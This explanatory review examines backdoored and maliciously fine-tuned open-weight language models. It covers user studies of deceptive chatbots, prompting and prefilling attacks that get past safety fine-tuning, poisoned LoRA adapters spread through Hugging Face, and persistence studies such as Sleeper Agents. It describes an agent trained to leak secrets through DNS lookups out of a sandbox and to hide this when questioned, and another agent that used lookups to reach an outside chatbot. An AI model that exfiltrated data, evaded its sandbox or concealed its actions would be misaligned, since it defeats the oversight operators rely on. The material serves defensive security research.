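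Steering scored slightly higher than prompting on misaligned behaviour, but its replies were much less relevant and coherent. Over all behaviours, average relevance was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for a prompted version of GPT-4. Coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for the prompted models. Bas and Novak found that the behaviour grew stronger with more steering up to a point, then weakened as the replies became incoherent. A steered chatbot that goes off topic when asked about passwords is less dangerous than a prompted one that gives a fluent but wrong answer.

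None of the scores measures how well the behaviour holds up when challenged, because the researchers did not contradict the models, ask them to stop or add a defensive prompt. The behaviour produced by a prompt that scores 89 might stop at the first objection, as the personas in Maiya and colleagues' experiment often did.

### Prompts against trained safeguards

Text can also sometimes override a model's trained good behaviour, even when its developers have reinforced it. Because anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it to be harmful, some developers have built safeguards meant to withstand such training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested whether those safeguards also withstand attacks that involve no training.

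The paper covers three models with between one and nine billion parameters. One had received safety training since its initial training on large amounts of text, and another had a "self-destructive" safeguard. One group of attacks combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. The other group suppressed refusals by altering the model's internal vectors. Harmful responses increased substantially, and the paper describes the safeguards as brittle under these less demanding attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and attributes the weakness to harmful knowledge that such safeguards leave in the model.

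Here the prompt is the attack and the trained behaviour is the defence, the reverse of their roles in the help chatbot. The results are still a strong objection to the general form of the claim, because an attacker could bypass some safeguards that researchers had designed to be hard to remove, without changing the weights. A behaviour can therefore resist fine-tuning without resisting prompts.

The explanation about leftover knowledge could also apply to malicious training. A model trained to recommend three-character passwords has probably not forgotten that long passwords are safer, and the right text might bring that knowledge out. Lit and colleagues overlook this possibility in their argument for the claim.

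The result may not carry over directly, for two reasons. The first group of attacks paired the system prompt with prefilling, so the prompt alone may have been less effective. Also, a person who gets round a safeguard knows what they want from the model, while the employee with a password question may not know anything is wrong.

An operator who distrusts a downloaded model can write both its system prompt and the start of its replies, and could use these to steer it back towards sound advice. An employee who only has access to a chat window usually cannot control either.

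## Whether users notice a chatbot trained to give bad advice

Most employees will try to bypass a malicious chatbot only if they notice something is wrong. Lit and colleagues studied whether 15 people who knew Windows but were not cybersecurity professionals would notice. The researchers said they were testing a new security chatbot and asked the participants to imagine setting up a laptop for a remote job. The five tasks were choosing a password, configuring the firewall, setting up antivirus software, deciding whether to encrypt the drive, and setting the screen lock.

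Participants worked in a real Windows system next to a chat window. They had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up. For the last two tasks, the researchers switched to a malicious chatbot without telling the participants.

Lit and colleagues made both chatbots by training Llama 3.2, an open-weight model from Meta, using LoRA on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. They trained the benign version lightly on correct advice and the malicious one on bad advice with false justifications, such as the claim that long passwords are outdated. The full training set had 6,655 question-answer pairs, but they don't say how many each model received.

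The study used five task orders, each made by moving the first task of the previous order to the end. Participants therefore did each task with the malicious chatbot in two orders and with the benign one in three. This varied which tasks each chatbot got, but the malicious one always came last, when participants may have been more tired or more used to following instructions.

### What the participants did

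Of the 15 participants, eight followed all the bad advice they received and four followed some, which leaves three who followed none. So 80% acted on at least one piece of bad advice, though the sample is small and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 96%. Each participant did two tasks with the malicious chatbot, so these figures imply that at least 20 of the 30 tasks were completed with bad advice, but Lit and colleagues give the total as 16.

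After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how trustworthy the instructions were. The researchers counted 4 and 5 as trust and 1 and 2 as distrust. For a rating of 3, they used the participant's comments, chat log and actions to decide. The table shows how many participants trusted and distrusted each chatbot, covering 70 of the 75 tasks.

| Task | Malicious advice | Benign chatbot: trusted / distrusted | Malicious chatbot: trusted / distrusted |
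|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Make it very short, or use a familiar name | 9 / 0 | 2 / 3 |
| Firewall | Open two ports to incoming traffic | 6 / 2 | 3 / 3 |
| Antivirus | Run more than one program at once | 8 / 0 | 4 / 2 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 8 / 1 | 1 / 4 |
| Screen lock | Disable it or set the longest delay | 3 / 5 | 1 / 5 |
| All tasks | | 34 / 8 | 11 / 17 |

Participants trusted the benign chatbot in 81% of these cases and the malicious one in 39%, so many of them did sense a problem.

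Participants believed the antivirus advice most. The chatbot said that a second antivirus program might catch what the first one missed, which sounds sensible, but two such programs can interfere with each other. Those who rejected this advice did so mostly because they had learned otherwise or distrusted chatbots in general. The screen-lock advice was easier to reject because anyone can see the risk of leaving a work computer unlocked. Four of six participants trusted the antivirus advice, and one of six trusted the screen-lock advice. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the participants' comments support the explanation that the screen-lock risk was easier to see.

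Malicious training may not fully explain the low trust in the screen-lock advice, since five of eight participants also distrusted the benign chatbot on this task. The benign chatbot had suggested delays of 30 or even 45 minutes without being trained to. It also told some participants that they could use two antivirus programs if only one scanned continuously, and none of them questioned this. An employee who receives one bad answer can't easily tell whether the chatbot is malicious or has made an ordinary mistake.

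### Distrusting the advice and following it

Participants who distrusted the chatbot often followed its advice anyway. Lit and colleagues count five participants who gave low ratings and disregarded the advice, and four who gave very low ratings but followed it. One participant had never configured a firewall and followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". Another said they would not trust a chatbot to help an average person secure a computer, yet opened the two ports. A third repeatedly asked for better reasons, did not get them, and still made a password from a person's name and a pet's name.

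No participant reported suspecting the deception before the researchers revealed it. One took the last few answers "with a grain of salt" but still thought the chatbot could be helpful in general. Participants like this one noticed doubtful advice but did not conclude that someone had tampered with the chatbot, so in a real company they might have had no reason to report it.

The experiment probably encouraged participants to follow the chatbot's advice, because the task descriptions told them to base their decisions on it and they knew the researchers were observing them. Lit and colleagues reply that an employee told to use a company chatbot would be under similar pressure. However, a real employee could usually search the web or ask a colleague, so the share who followed the advice may be higher than in an ordinary office.

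### Correct directions from a malicious chatbot

The malicious chatbot advised one participant not to encrypt the drive. The participant asked how to do it anyway and encrypted the drive using the chatbot's instructions, which were correct. According to Lit and colleagues, every participant who asked the malicious chatbot for help with encryption could open the right software by following its directions.

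In a pilot study with three people, both chatbots invented buttons and menus, so the researchers added correct Windows directions to the training data. The malicious model therefore learned to give bad advice about whether to encrypt, but accurate directions for doing it. A tester who asked only for directions would have found nothing wrong.

Accurate directions also seemed to make the chatbot more convincing. One participant's trust rose from 2 to 3 between the encryption and screen-lock tasks, apparently because the chatbot had correctly described where to find a setting, even though the participant rejected its advice to disable the lock. In the pilot, one person stopped trusting the chatbot completely after it gave wrong directions and then bad password advice. Lit and colleagues suggest that chatbots should display advice separately from step-by-step instructions, and that company chatbots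 should link to security policies on a trusted internal server so that employees can check the advice.

### The claim about LoRA in the experiment

Lit and colleagues based their design partly on the claim that LoRA makes malicious behaviour harder to bypass, but they could not test this claim without a prompted chatbot for comparison. Their training data included several versions of the same question, which should help the behaviour carry over to new wordings. They never measured whether it did, and the appendices contain no such test.

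Some of the conversations count against the claim. The chatbot told one participant that encryption was unnecessary, but also that encrypting the data drive was "a smart move". Lit and colleagues attribute the second answer partly to the model's original training. Another participant wrote that the chatbot was wrong about encryption "until I guided it to the correct answer". A third asked how particular antivirus brands compared, rather than how to set up the laptop, and never received the advice to run several programs at once.

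These cases show that users could sometimes avoid or reverse the trained behaviour through ordinary conversation. They don't show how often this would work, or whether it would have worked better against a malicious prompt. The technical comparisons by Coalson and colleagues and by Maiya and colleagues are better evidence for the claim.

Lit and colleagues also discuss an earlier study in which prompt engineering made a security chatbot's advice more effective. They conclude from it that a malicious prompt could be just as effective at causing a security breach. If so, this kind of attack does not require training the model.

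### Deceiving users with a prompt alone

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* reports a much larger experiment that changed only the system prompt. The researchers built 12 chatbots by combining four prompts with three open-weight models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. They randomly assigned each of the 502 participants to one chatbot, with 40 to 45 people per chatbot, and did not reveal the purpose until the end. One prompt was benign. The other three told the model to collect personal information in different ways:

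- **Direct:** ask for it openly.
- **User-benefit:** answer the user's question first, then ask.
- **Reciprocal:** also respond with empathy, share short stories about other people's experiences and promise confidentiality.

All three malicious prompts drew out significantly more personal information than the benign one. King's College London's news summary of the study, *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information*, reports a difference of up to 12.5 times, but the paper's text does not give this ratio. Most people told the benign chatbots almost nothing, and a baseline close to zero can make the ratio very large.

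The chatbots with direct and user-benefit prompts collected the most information, but participants considered them riskier and more often gave them false details. The researchers confirmed false details from 40 participants, either by checking the conversations against recruitment records or by spotting obvious pseudonyms. Of these, 33 had used a direct or user-benefit chatbot, four a reciprocal one and three a benign one. The reciprocal chatbots collected less information, but participants trusted them about as much as the benign ones and were no more likely to report giving false details. None of their users complained of discomfort, although a few found the stories about other people inauthentic.

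A separate group of 50 people could enter personal details in an optional web form that promised a more personalised chatbot. 24% gave any information, compared with 97.5% and 93% of the people who used the user-benefit and reciprocal versions of Llama 3 70B. The researchers chose these two versions because they had been the most successful, so the gap would probably be smaller for the average malicious chatbot. People also gave more detailed information in the conversations, for example about relationships and health, than in the three short free-text answers on the forms.

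The prompts had weaknesses too. The models refused plain instructions to collect personal information, so the researchers had to word the prompts to get around this. Mistral often stopped following its prompt even when participants weren't trying to bypass it. It usually asked for personal information in the first two or three exchanges, but once participants asked it questions, it just answered them. A trained version might have persisted longer, but the study did not include one.

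The two experiments show that an attacker can deceive users without training a model. They don't show which method deceives more people, because handing over personal details is different from following bad security advice.

The choice between LoRA training and a malicious prompt might make little difference if users don't challenge the chatbot, because resistance to counter-instructions only helps the attacker when users give them. In both studies, the chatbot's believability mattered a great deal. People were more suspicious of abrupt personal questions and advice that contradicted what they knew than of friendly questions and plausible explanations.

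Other experiments have deceived people by giving chatbots hidden aims. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 participants rated several options before and after talking to a chatbot. Those who talked to manipulative chatbots moved towards harmful options, and chatbots given established manipulation strategies as well as a hidden aim did no more harm than those given only the hidden aim. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also used prompts to give a model covert goals, in nine experiments with 10,101 participants.

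### Helping people notice

People may miss subtler attacks more often than they missed the bad security advice. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants worked with AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email. The researchers manipulated the agents' inputs, memory or tools without retraining the models. In one task, hidden text in a CV changed how the agent ranked job applicants. When participants had seen only a general warning at the start, they noticed something unusual in 8.6% of cases, and only 2.7% of participants correctly identified an attack.

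These rates are much lower than the distrust in the laptop experiment, but the two studies measured different things. Lit and colleagues asked people to rate the chatbot's trustworthiness after every task, which may have made them more suspicious. Some of their bad advice was also easy to recognise, whereas an applicant's altered ranking looks much like an honest one.

Technical expertise did not help. With the general warning, technical professionals noticed a problem in 6.8% of cases, compared with 9.6% for other participants. When a coding assistant recommended a malicious software package, none of the professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence that experts do worse. Still, a company shouldn't assume that its IT staff would spot a manipulated chatbot.

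More prominent warnings helped somewhat. The detection rate rose to 20.0% with a reminder beside every reply and to 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the task when the agent's output was suspicious.

Specific explanations of a malicious chatbot's tactics can greatly reduce its influence. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) prompted Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to pursue a hidden harmful aim, such as steering people who asked about money towards risky decisions. Of the 488 participants, 238 used an interface that labelled manipulative replies, highlighted the relevant words and explained the tactic and possible motive. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of the other participants.

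The researchers had told the chatbot to choose its tactic before writing each reply, and this interface read that choice. A warning system at a company that had unknowingly installed a malicious adapter would have to work from the conversation alone. Two human annotators who tried to identify the tactics that way agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35–0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels agreed with theirs hardly better than chance, at 0.01–0.11.

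## How poisoned adapters and models reach their users

Instead of training its own chatbot for security questions, a company can download an adapter already trained for the job from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. If the adapter's creator trained it to recommend three-character passwords, the company installs that malicious behaviour along with the adapter. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through a component they obtain from someone else.

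### From the maker to the finished product

Adapters spread easily because they are small. An adapter for Llama-2-7B is about 10 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full model (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*). Lelle describes adapters as the dominant format for distributing fine-tuned language models. Base models usually come from well-known developers, but many adapters come from individuals the downloader knows nothing about. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* that no recognised body vets or certifies adapters.

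Makers of adapters don't have to publish their training data. Chen and colleagues found that about 89% of the adapters in their survey either came without their training data or used public datasets. Because the figure combines the two groups, it doesn't show how many adapters came without their data. Even when a maker names a public dataset, the downloader has only the maker's word that they added nothing to it.

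When the maker uploads the adapter, scanning services may check the files for malicious code. They don't test whether the adapter behaves as described.

The IT department can check that it has received the right file by computing the file's hash, a short code that changes whenever anyone alters the contents, and comparing it with the published one. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a blog post replying to an essay by the software-security company Semgrep, argues that the real problem is knowing where a file came from, rather than open weights as such. A maliciously fine-tuned model has a different hash from the original, so a company that accepts only the original developer's hash won't install it by accident. But this protects only people who want the original. Someone looking for a new password-advice adapter has no trusted hash to compare it with, and a malicious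 file will match the hash its own maker published.

The department will probably try the adapter on some typical questions before using it, but those questions could easily miss a backdoor. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* makes the same point about formal evaluations, which "only sample behavior". The company's staff gave themselves a day to train a small Qwen model with LoRA and merged the adapter into the model.

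Li and colleagues describe the open sharing of adapters and merged weights as commonplace. When an adapter has been merged into a model, people who download the complete model may not learn that it contains one. Someone else may then, in good faith, compress the merged model to run on a laptop, combine it with another model, and upload the result under a new name. Each version has a new hash, so if Hugging Face removes the original adapter, a search for its hash won't find the copies.

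In the last step, a company connects the model to its own software. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) describes how developers take fine-tuned models, merges, compressed versions and adapters from public hubs and give them access to tools. A reviewer can read the finished product's system prompt and test its answers. An employee who uses the product sees a chat window with the company's name and has no way of knowing whether a stranger's adapter was added to the model several uploads earlier.

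### Safe to load, malicious to run

An older way of saving models uses Python's pickle format, whose files can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads them. In 2024, the software-security company JFrog reported finding malicious pickle files on public hubs. To reduce this risk, developers created safetensors, a format that stores weights only as data, and scanners that look for malicious code in pickle files.

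These measures deal with code that runs on loading, but an adapter can make a model give bad advice without any such code. Like any LoRA adapter, it consists of the matrices A and B, so numbers in the file are not suspicious, and the file alone doesn't show what they will do. In the two-dimensional example, the malicious adapter contained four numbers, a row (1, 0) and a column (0, 1). A harmless adapter for another base model could contain the same four numbers if the first number in that model's vectors measured something other than passwords.

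Haryati and Zychlinski conclude that a model can be safe to load and still malicious to run. A malware scan that finds no malicious code does not show that the model gives good advice. Researchers do have methods that examine the weights or the model's internal vectors, and Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes work towards a practical scanner for backdoors. Haryati and Zychlinski therefore go too far when they claim that no scanner can detect trained behaviour until the right context appears.

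Safetensors also protects only the file that uses it, so a repository (the folder in which a maker publishes a model) can still contain a malicious script alongside a harmless weights file.

### Poisoned adapters that still do their job

To attract downloads, a malicious adapter should also be good at its advertised task. Liu and colleagues tested whether this is possible with one adapter for programming and one for mathematics. They poisoned both so that Llama-2-7B would mention Amazon when asked about OpenAI.

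| | Programming adapter | Mathematics adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Task score with no adapter | 17.4% | 27.7% |
| Task score with the clean adapter | 19.8% | 30.2% |
| Task score with the poisoned adapter | 19.4% | 29.9% |
| Answers with the inserted name, clean adapter | 0% | 0% |
| Answers with the inserted name, poisoned adapter | 85% | 92.5% |

Poisoning lowered the score on each task by less than half a percentage point, so a user who compared scores would conclude that the adapter was an improvement. The attack success rates are less precise than they look, since they are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the researchers asked only 40 questions.

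In another version, the poisoned adapters made answers about Joe Biden more negative. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is more positive, the average score fell from 73.1 to 29.7 with the programming adapter and from 76.2 to 31.8 with the mathematics adapter. Both adapters still improved performance on their advertised tasks.

Liu and colleagues then removed the part of the poisoned mathematics adapter that acted on one type of layer. The share of answers containing the inserted name fell from 92.5% to 35%, while the mathematics score stayed about the same. The useful and malicious behaviours therefore depended partly on different parts of the adapter, which suggests that an attacker could make them separately and combine them.

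This is the idea behind LoRATK, the name that a later version of the work gives to the attack. The attacker trains one malicious adapter and combines it with many useful ones, without retraining any of them. If D₁ is the correction from a useful adapter and D₂ the correction from the malicious one, a layer that uses both computes

output = Wx + D₁x + D₂x

For an ordinary mathematics question, D₂x may be close to zero, so the useful adapter works almost as before. D₂x is large for inputs that trigger the malicious adapter. In a real model the two corrections can also interfere, because each changes the vectors that later layers receive. Where the combination does work, producing more poisoned adapters takes almost no extra training. Someone with a hundred useful adapters could train one malicious adapter, combine it with each of them, and publish a hundred poisoned adapters.

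Results on Llama-2-7B may not carry over to current models. Li and colleagues retested several older attacks under common conditions and found that some no longer worked well. Attacks that edit weights directly had less effect on modern open-weight models, and a backdoor that was supposed to transfer between languages failed completely in models with one to four billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues studied an attacker who downloads a popular adapter, produces a poisoned version that does the same job, and uploads it for others to find. They showed that the attack works even if the adapter's maker withholds the training data and the attacker therefore can't add bad examples to it and train again. They poisoned six published adapters, including a chatbot, a medical adviser and a tool for hiding personal details in text, and report that all six still performed their original tasks.

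The new method's main improvement over earlier attacks was a lower false trigger rate, the share of inputs without the trigger that still set off the malicious behaviour. Attackers want this rate low because every false activation could expose them. The new method cut it by 50–70% in four of the six adapters, with an attack success rate comparable to earlier methods. A rate of 20%, for example, would fall to between 6% and 10%. Testers who rely on a backdoor going off by accident would then have to ask two to three times as many questions for the same chance of seeing it.

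### A high score that may mean nothing

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical security team that uses a language model to sort alerts about suspicious programs. The team finds a fine-tuned version of its model with a better benchmark score and switches to it, unaware that someone has trained it to dismiss all alerts about one user. To test this scenario, the researchers fine-tuned each of two open-weight models twice on artificial alerts, once with correct labels and once with added examples that labelled this user's malicious alerts as harmless.

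| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall accuracy** | | |
| Before fine-tuning | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Clean training | 96% | 86% |
| Poisoned training | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| **Chosen user's malicious alerts dismissed** | | |
| Before fine-tuning | 0% | 0% |
| Clean training | 20% | 71% |
| Poisoned training | 100% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen describe the result as a perfect backdoor in models that otherwise look much better than before. The figures could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the poisoned models called every alert harmless and the untrained Qwen model called every alert malicious. In the ordinary dataset, 85% of the alerts were harmless, so a model that called them all harmless would score about 85%. Both poisoned models had 82.7% accuracy and the untrained model had 17.3%. These add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the poisoned and untrained models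 gave opposite answers on every alert.

Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how many malicious alerts about other users the poisoned models dismissed. If the models dismissed those too, the training did not produce a targeted backdoor, and a few tests with real threats would have exposed the problem. The warning about benchmark scores would still hold, because a model that detected nothing could raise the team's accuracy from 18% to 83%.

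### How little the training costs

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, showed how cheaply one person can poison an open-weight model. According to the technology site Digital Trends, which cites The Register, she first trained a model to change its JavaScript coding conventions, and it did so even when told not to. She then trained a model to write code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on someone else's computer. Ten poisoned examples were enough, and the whole process took about an hour and cost less than $100.

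The first experiment is limited evidence that trained behaviour can withstand a direct instruction. The report says the model wrote vulnerable code "reliably", but gives no success rate and doesn't describe how Paxton-Fear tested it. She also found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones. This agrees with Lelle's result for two sizes of Qwen, but Li and colleagues found no consistent relationship between model size and attack success.

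Other demonstrations point to similarly low costs. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how a researcher used one LoRA adapter per model to put a backdoor into five open-weight models with different architectures. When asked to change files in the Linux kernel, the models inserted potentially malicious code in 100% of their answers. They behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. Haryati and Zychlinski cite a demonstration by the security company ProjectDiscovery in which training a backdoor for a coding agent cost less than $50.

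These amounts cover only the training. An attacker also has to make the model look trustworthy and attract downloads, and none of these demonstrations tested how hard that is.

### An agent trained to leak a secret

An agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot that recommends short passwords does harm only if somebody follows the advice. Haryati and Zychlinski used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B to steal a secret, such as the key to an online service, from the computer environment it works in as an agent. The model did this once, at the start of a conversation, and then answered the user's question without mentioning it. It behaved harmlessly when it had no access to the necessary tool, as in an ordinary chat window, so an operator who tested it there would have found nothing wrong.

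Operators often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit the damage they can do. The sandbox in this experiment blocked all network traffic except domain-name lookups, which computers use to find the address of a website. The model sent the secret out through those lookups. Haryati and Zychlinski checked this by reconstructing secrets from the lookup records alone, including one they had created after training ended.

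They also tried to stop the model with four system prompts that forbade the behaviour, testing each with five tool-use formats. The model leaked the secret in all 20 cases. When they questioned it directly in ten further trials, it never revealed what it had done. If those ten trials were independent, the result would still be compatible with a true disclosure rate of up to about 30%.

This clearly supports the claim that prompts can fail to override trained behaviour, although Zhao and colleagues' safety prompt was much more successful. But the 20 cases involved only four prompts and one model, and no version of the agent received its malicious instructions in a prompt. The study therefore can't show how much harder the trained version was to stop than a prompted one.

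Measures outside the model worked much better. When the researchers allowed lookups only for approved addresses, the secret did not leak, and the refused lookups served as a warning. The attack also works only if the software runs the model's first command without asking anyone and a valuable secret is within reach. Haryati and Zychlinski acknowledge that the attack fails if any of these conditions is missing, although they also write that every download of such a model would be a compromise.

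Restricting lookups is useful even when nobody has tampered with the model. Haryati and Zychlinski describe an incident at OpenAI in which an agent with no malicious training found that lookups still worked in its sandbox and used them to consult an outside chatbot.

### Attacks found in the wild

Real attackers have used simpler methods. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information from text. The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers soon published a fake version on Hugging Face with a nearly identical name and OpenAI's description copied word for word. They instructed users to run a script to set up the model. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that took screenshots and stole data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and other software.

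The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. Someone had probably inflated these numbers to make the repository look trustworthy, so they are weak evidence of how many people ran its malicious script. Security researchers found six more repositories with a similar script. Hugging Face disabled access to the fake model.

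Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a different kind of attack. He scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models, or about one in 655,000, which he traced to two actors. The five models had 2,428 downloads in total. The number of victims may be lower than the title suggests, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and someone who downloads a file may never use it.

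One of the two actors uploaded two models with a program for controlling Windows computers hidden at the end of each file, after the weights. Software that runs models ignores this part of a GGUF file. The chat templates were not malicious until the actor later rewrote them so that the models would prompt users to run a command that unpacked the program. An operator who checked the templates only on the day of the upload would have missed this, so operators need to check a model again when they update it. The second actor's templates gave coding agents hidden instructions to download and run a script.

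The two incidents and the research attacks have different outcomes when an operator moves only the weights into a clean file with a clean template.

| Attack | Where the malicious part was | After keeping only the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fake OpenAI model, May 2026 | A script in the repository | Removed |
| First actor in the November 2026 scan | A program at the end of the file, and the template | Removed |
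| Second actor in the November 2026 scan | The template | Removed |
| Research attacks by Liu, Chen, Haryati and others | The trained weights | Remains |

Düzgün offers a free tool for this kind of cleaning. It finds malicious templates and hidden data, then rebuilds the file without changing the weights. This is the right remedy for the attacks he found, but a model trained to behave maliciously would behave just as badly after the rebuild, even though its file would look clean.

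### Why no confirmed case is weak evidence

Neither incident is a confirmed case of malicious trained weights, and the weight-based attacks on agents that Haryati and Zychlinski compare with their own are research demonstrations. The lack of a confirmed case is evidence that attackers don't use this method only to the extent that someone would probably have noticed if they did.

Let p be the probability, before any search, that such models are in circulation, and d the probability that a search would find one if they are. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

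p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 50%, a search that would find such a model 90% of the time, but finds nothing, lowers the probability to 9%. A search that would find one 5% of the time lowers it only to 49%. These numbers are invented, but Düzgün's scan is clearly closer to the second case. It covered every public repository, but it looked for scripts, templates and hidden programs and didn't test how the weights make a model behave, so it provides almost no evidence about trained backdoors.

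Victims are also less likely to report this kind of attack. Malware leaves a program and traces of its network connections, which investigators can study and match with other incidents, while bad password advice leaves only a sentence in a chat log. Even the participants who distrusted Lit and colleagues' chatbot did not suspect tampering, and a company might likewise replace a poor model without investigating the cause.

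Still, such attacks could really be rare. A thief who wants passwords can get them immediately with a malicious script, while a model that recommends weak passwords helps only if someone follows the advice and the thief can then reach the account. Training a backdoor also takes more skill than copying a description and attaching a script, even if it costs less than $100.

This argument is weaker for agents, because a model that can run commands can steal data directly, as Haryati and Zychlinski's model did. The second actor in Düzgün's scan was already targeting coding agents, though through the template.

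## Whether later fine-tuning removes the behaviour

If the IT department trains the downloaded help chatbot further on the company's own manuals, this may or may not accidentally remove the bad password advice. Whether the advice survives matters mainly when the malicious adapter has been merged into the model, because the department can stop loading an adapter that is still a separate file.

A malicious prompt has no counterpart to this kind of persistence, because its effect ends when the operator deletes the text.

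### What clean examples can change

Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix in response to the model's errors on the training examples. For a single layer with a simple (squared) measure of error, one example changes the matrix by

change = −η · e · xᵀ

Here x is the input vector, e is the error (the layer's output minus the output the trainer wants), and η is the step size. A number in the matrix stays the same if the entry of x it multiplies is zero.

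In the two-dimensional example, merging produces a matrix whose lower row is (1, 1). The attacker changed the first number in that row from 0 to 1. If the behaviour is a backdoor, the first number of the input is 0 unless the trigger is present. Suppose the company trains the model to turn an ordinary input, (0, 5), into a new output, (0, 7). The training changes the second number in the row, but the first stays at exactly 1, however many such examples the company uses.

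If the behaviour is unconditional, every question about passwords has a non-zero first number. For the input (3, 5), the right output is (3, 5), but the merged model gives (3, 8). A training step just large enough to correct this answer lowers the attacker's number from 1 to 0.74. Correcting the answer to a second question, (3, −1), lowers it to −0.06, close to the original 0. This works only if the company's examples include questions about passwords. Training on printer manuals might not change the bad advice at all.

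Real triggers share features with ordinary text, so clean training can disturb a backdoor too, but it doesn't always. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) gave language models several backdoors with harmless effects, such as switching to French or writing in capitals. As a control, they trained the models on ordinary web text without triggers, and this left the attack success rates unchanged in Llama-3.1-8B. The control run lasted only 20 training steps, and the text had no particular connection with the backdoors.

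### From *Sleeper Agents* to open-weight models

In the best-known study of this question, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and code with exploitable flaws when it gave another. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), three kinds of safety training did not reliably remove this backdoor: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Prompts that only resembled the trigger were then less likely to set off the backdoor, so a tester could have wrongly concluded that the model was safer.

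Hubinger and colleagues put these backdoors in deliberately, so their results don't show whether models become deceptive on their own or how many released models contain a backdoor.

Later studies of open-weight models used different backdoors and training, so they are not exact replications. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, gave three Qwen coding models a backdoor that made them leak credentials when working as agents. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting company might, first on examples of successful programming work and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded solved tasks. They also tested a version of each model in which the attacker had used a merged LoRA adapter to strengthen the backdoor before release. The table shows the attack success rate, which started at 100% for the ordinary backdoor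 in all three models.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor but never all of it, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. Each figure comes from 100 test inputs, so a change of one or two points is not meaningful. In a second test, where the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues could not explain the increase.

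The attacker who strengthened the backdoor had no access to the company's training data but knew what kind of work the agent would do and which software would run it. A company could also easily have noticed the attack in the largest model by comparing it with the original. The original solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard programming benchmark, and the version with the ordinary backdoor solved 6.7%.

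The same study provides some incidental evidence about unconditional behaviour. When Zhan and colleagues left out parts of their strengthening method, two of the resulting 7-billion-parameter models misbehaved on 99% and 87% of inputs without the trigger. In both, the attack success rate fell to 0% during the first pass through the clean training data. This would be expected if clean examples expose unconditional behaviour, but the researchers caution that the two models also differed from the full version in another way that could have made the behaviour easier to erase.

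Unconditional behaviour is probably easier to train away than a backdoor, but there is little direct evidence for this. The result of fine-tuning can also depend on superficial properties of the training data, as Rao and colleagues found with emergent misalignment.

### A backdoor built to last

Despite the small remainders in the table, a company that retrains the models it downloads may still be at risk, because an attack can be designed to survive retraining. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI, describes such an attack and tests it on three models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The simulated company first trained each model on clean examples of the task the attacker had poisoned, judging whether film reviews were positive, and then on programming and mathematics. The table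 gives the range of attack success rates across the three models.

| Attack | At release | After clean film reviews | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data poisoning | 46–100% | 0–70% | 0–10% |
| Direct editing of the weights | 49–69% | 48–54% | 51–55% |
| New attack | 100% | 100% | 99–100% |

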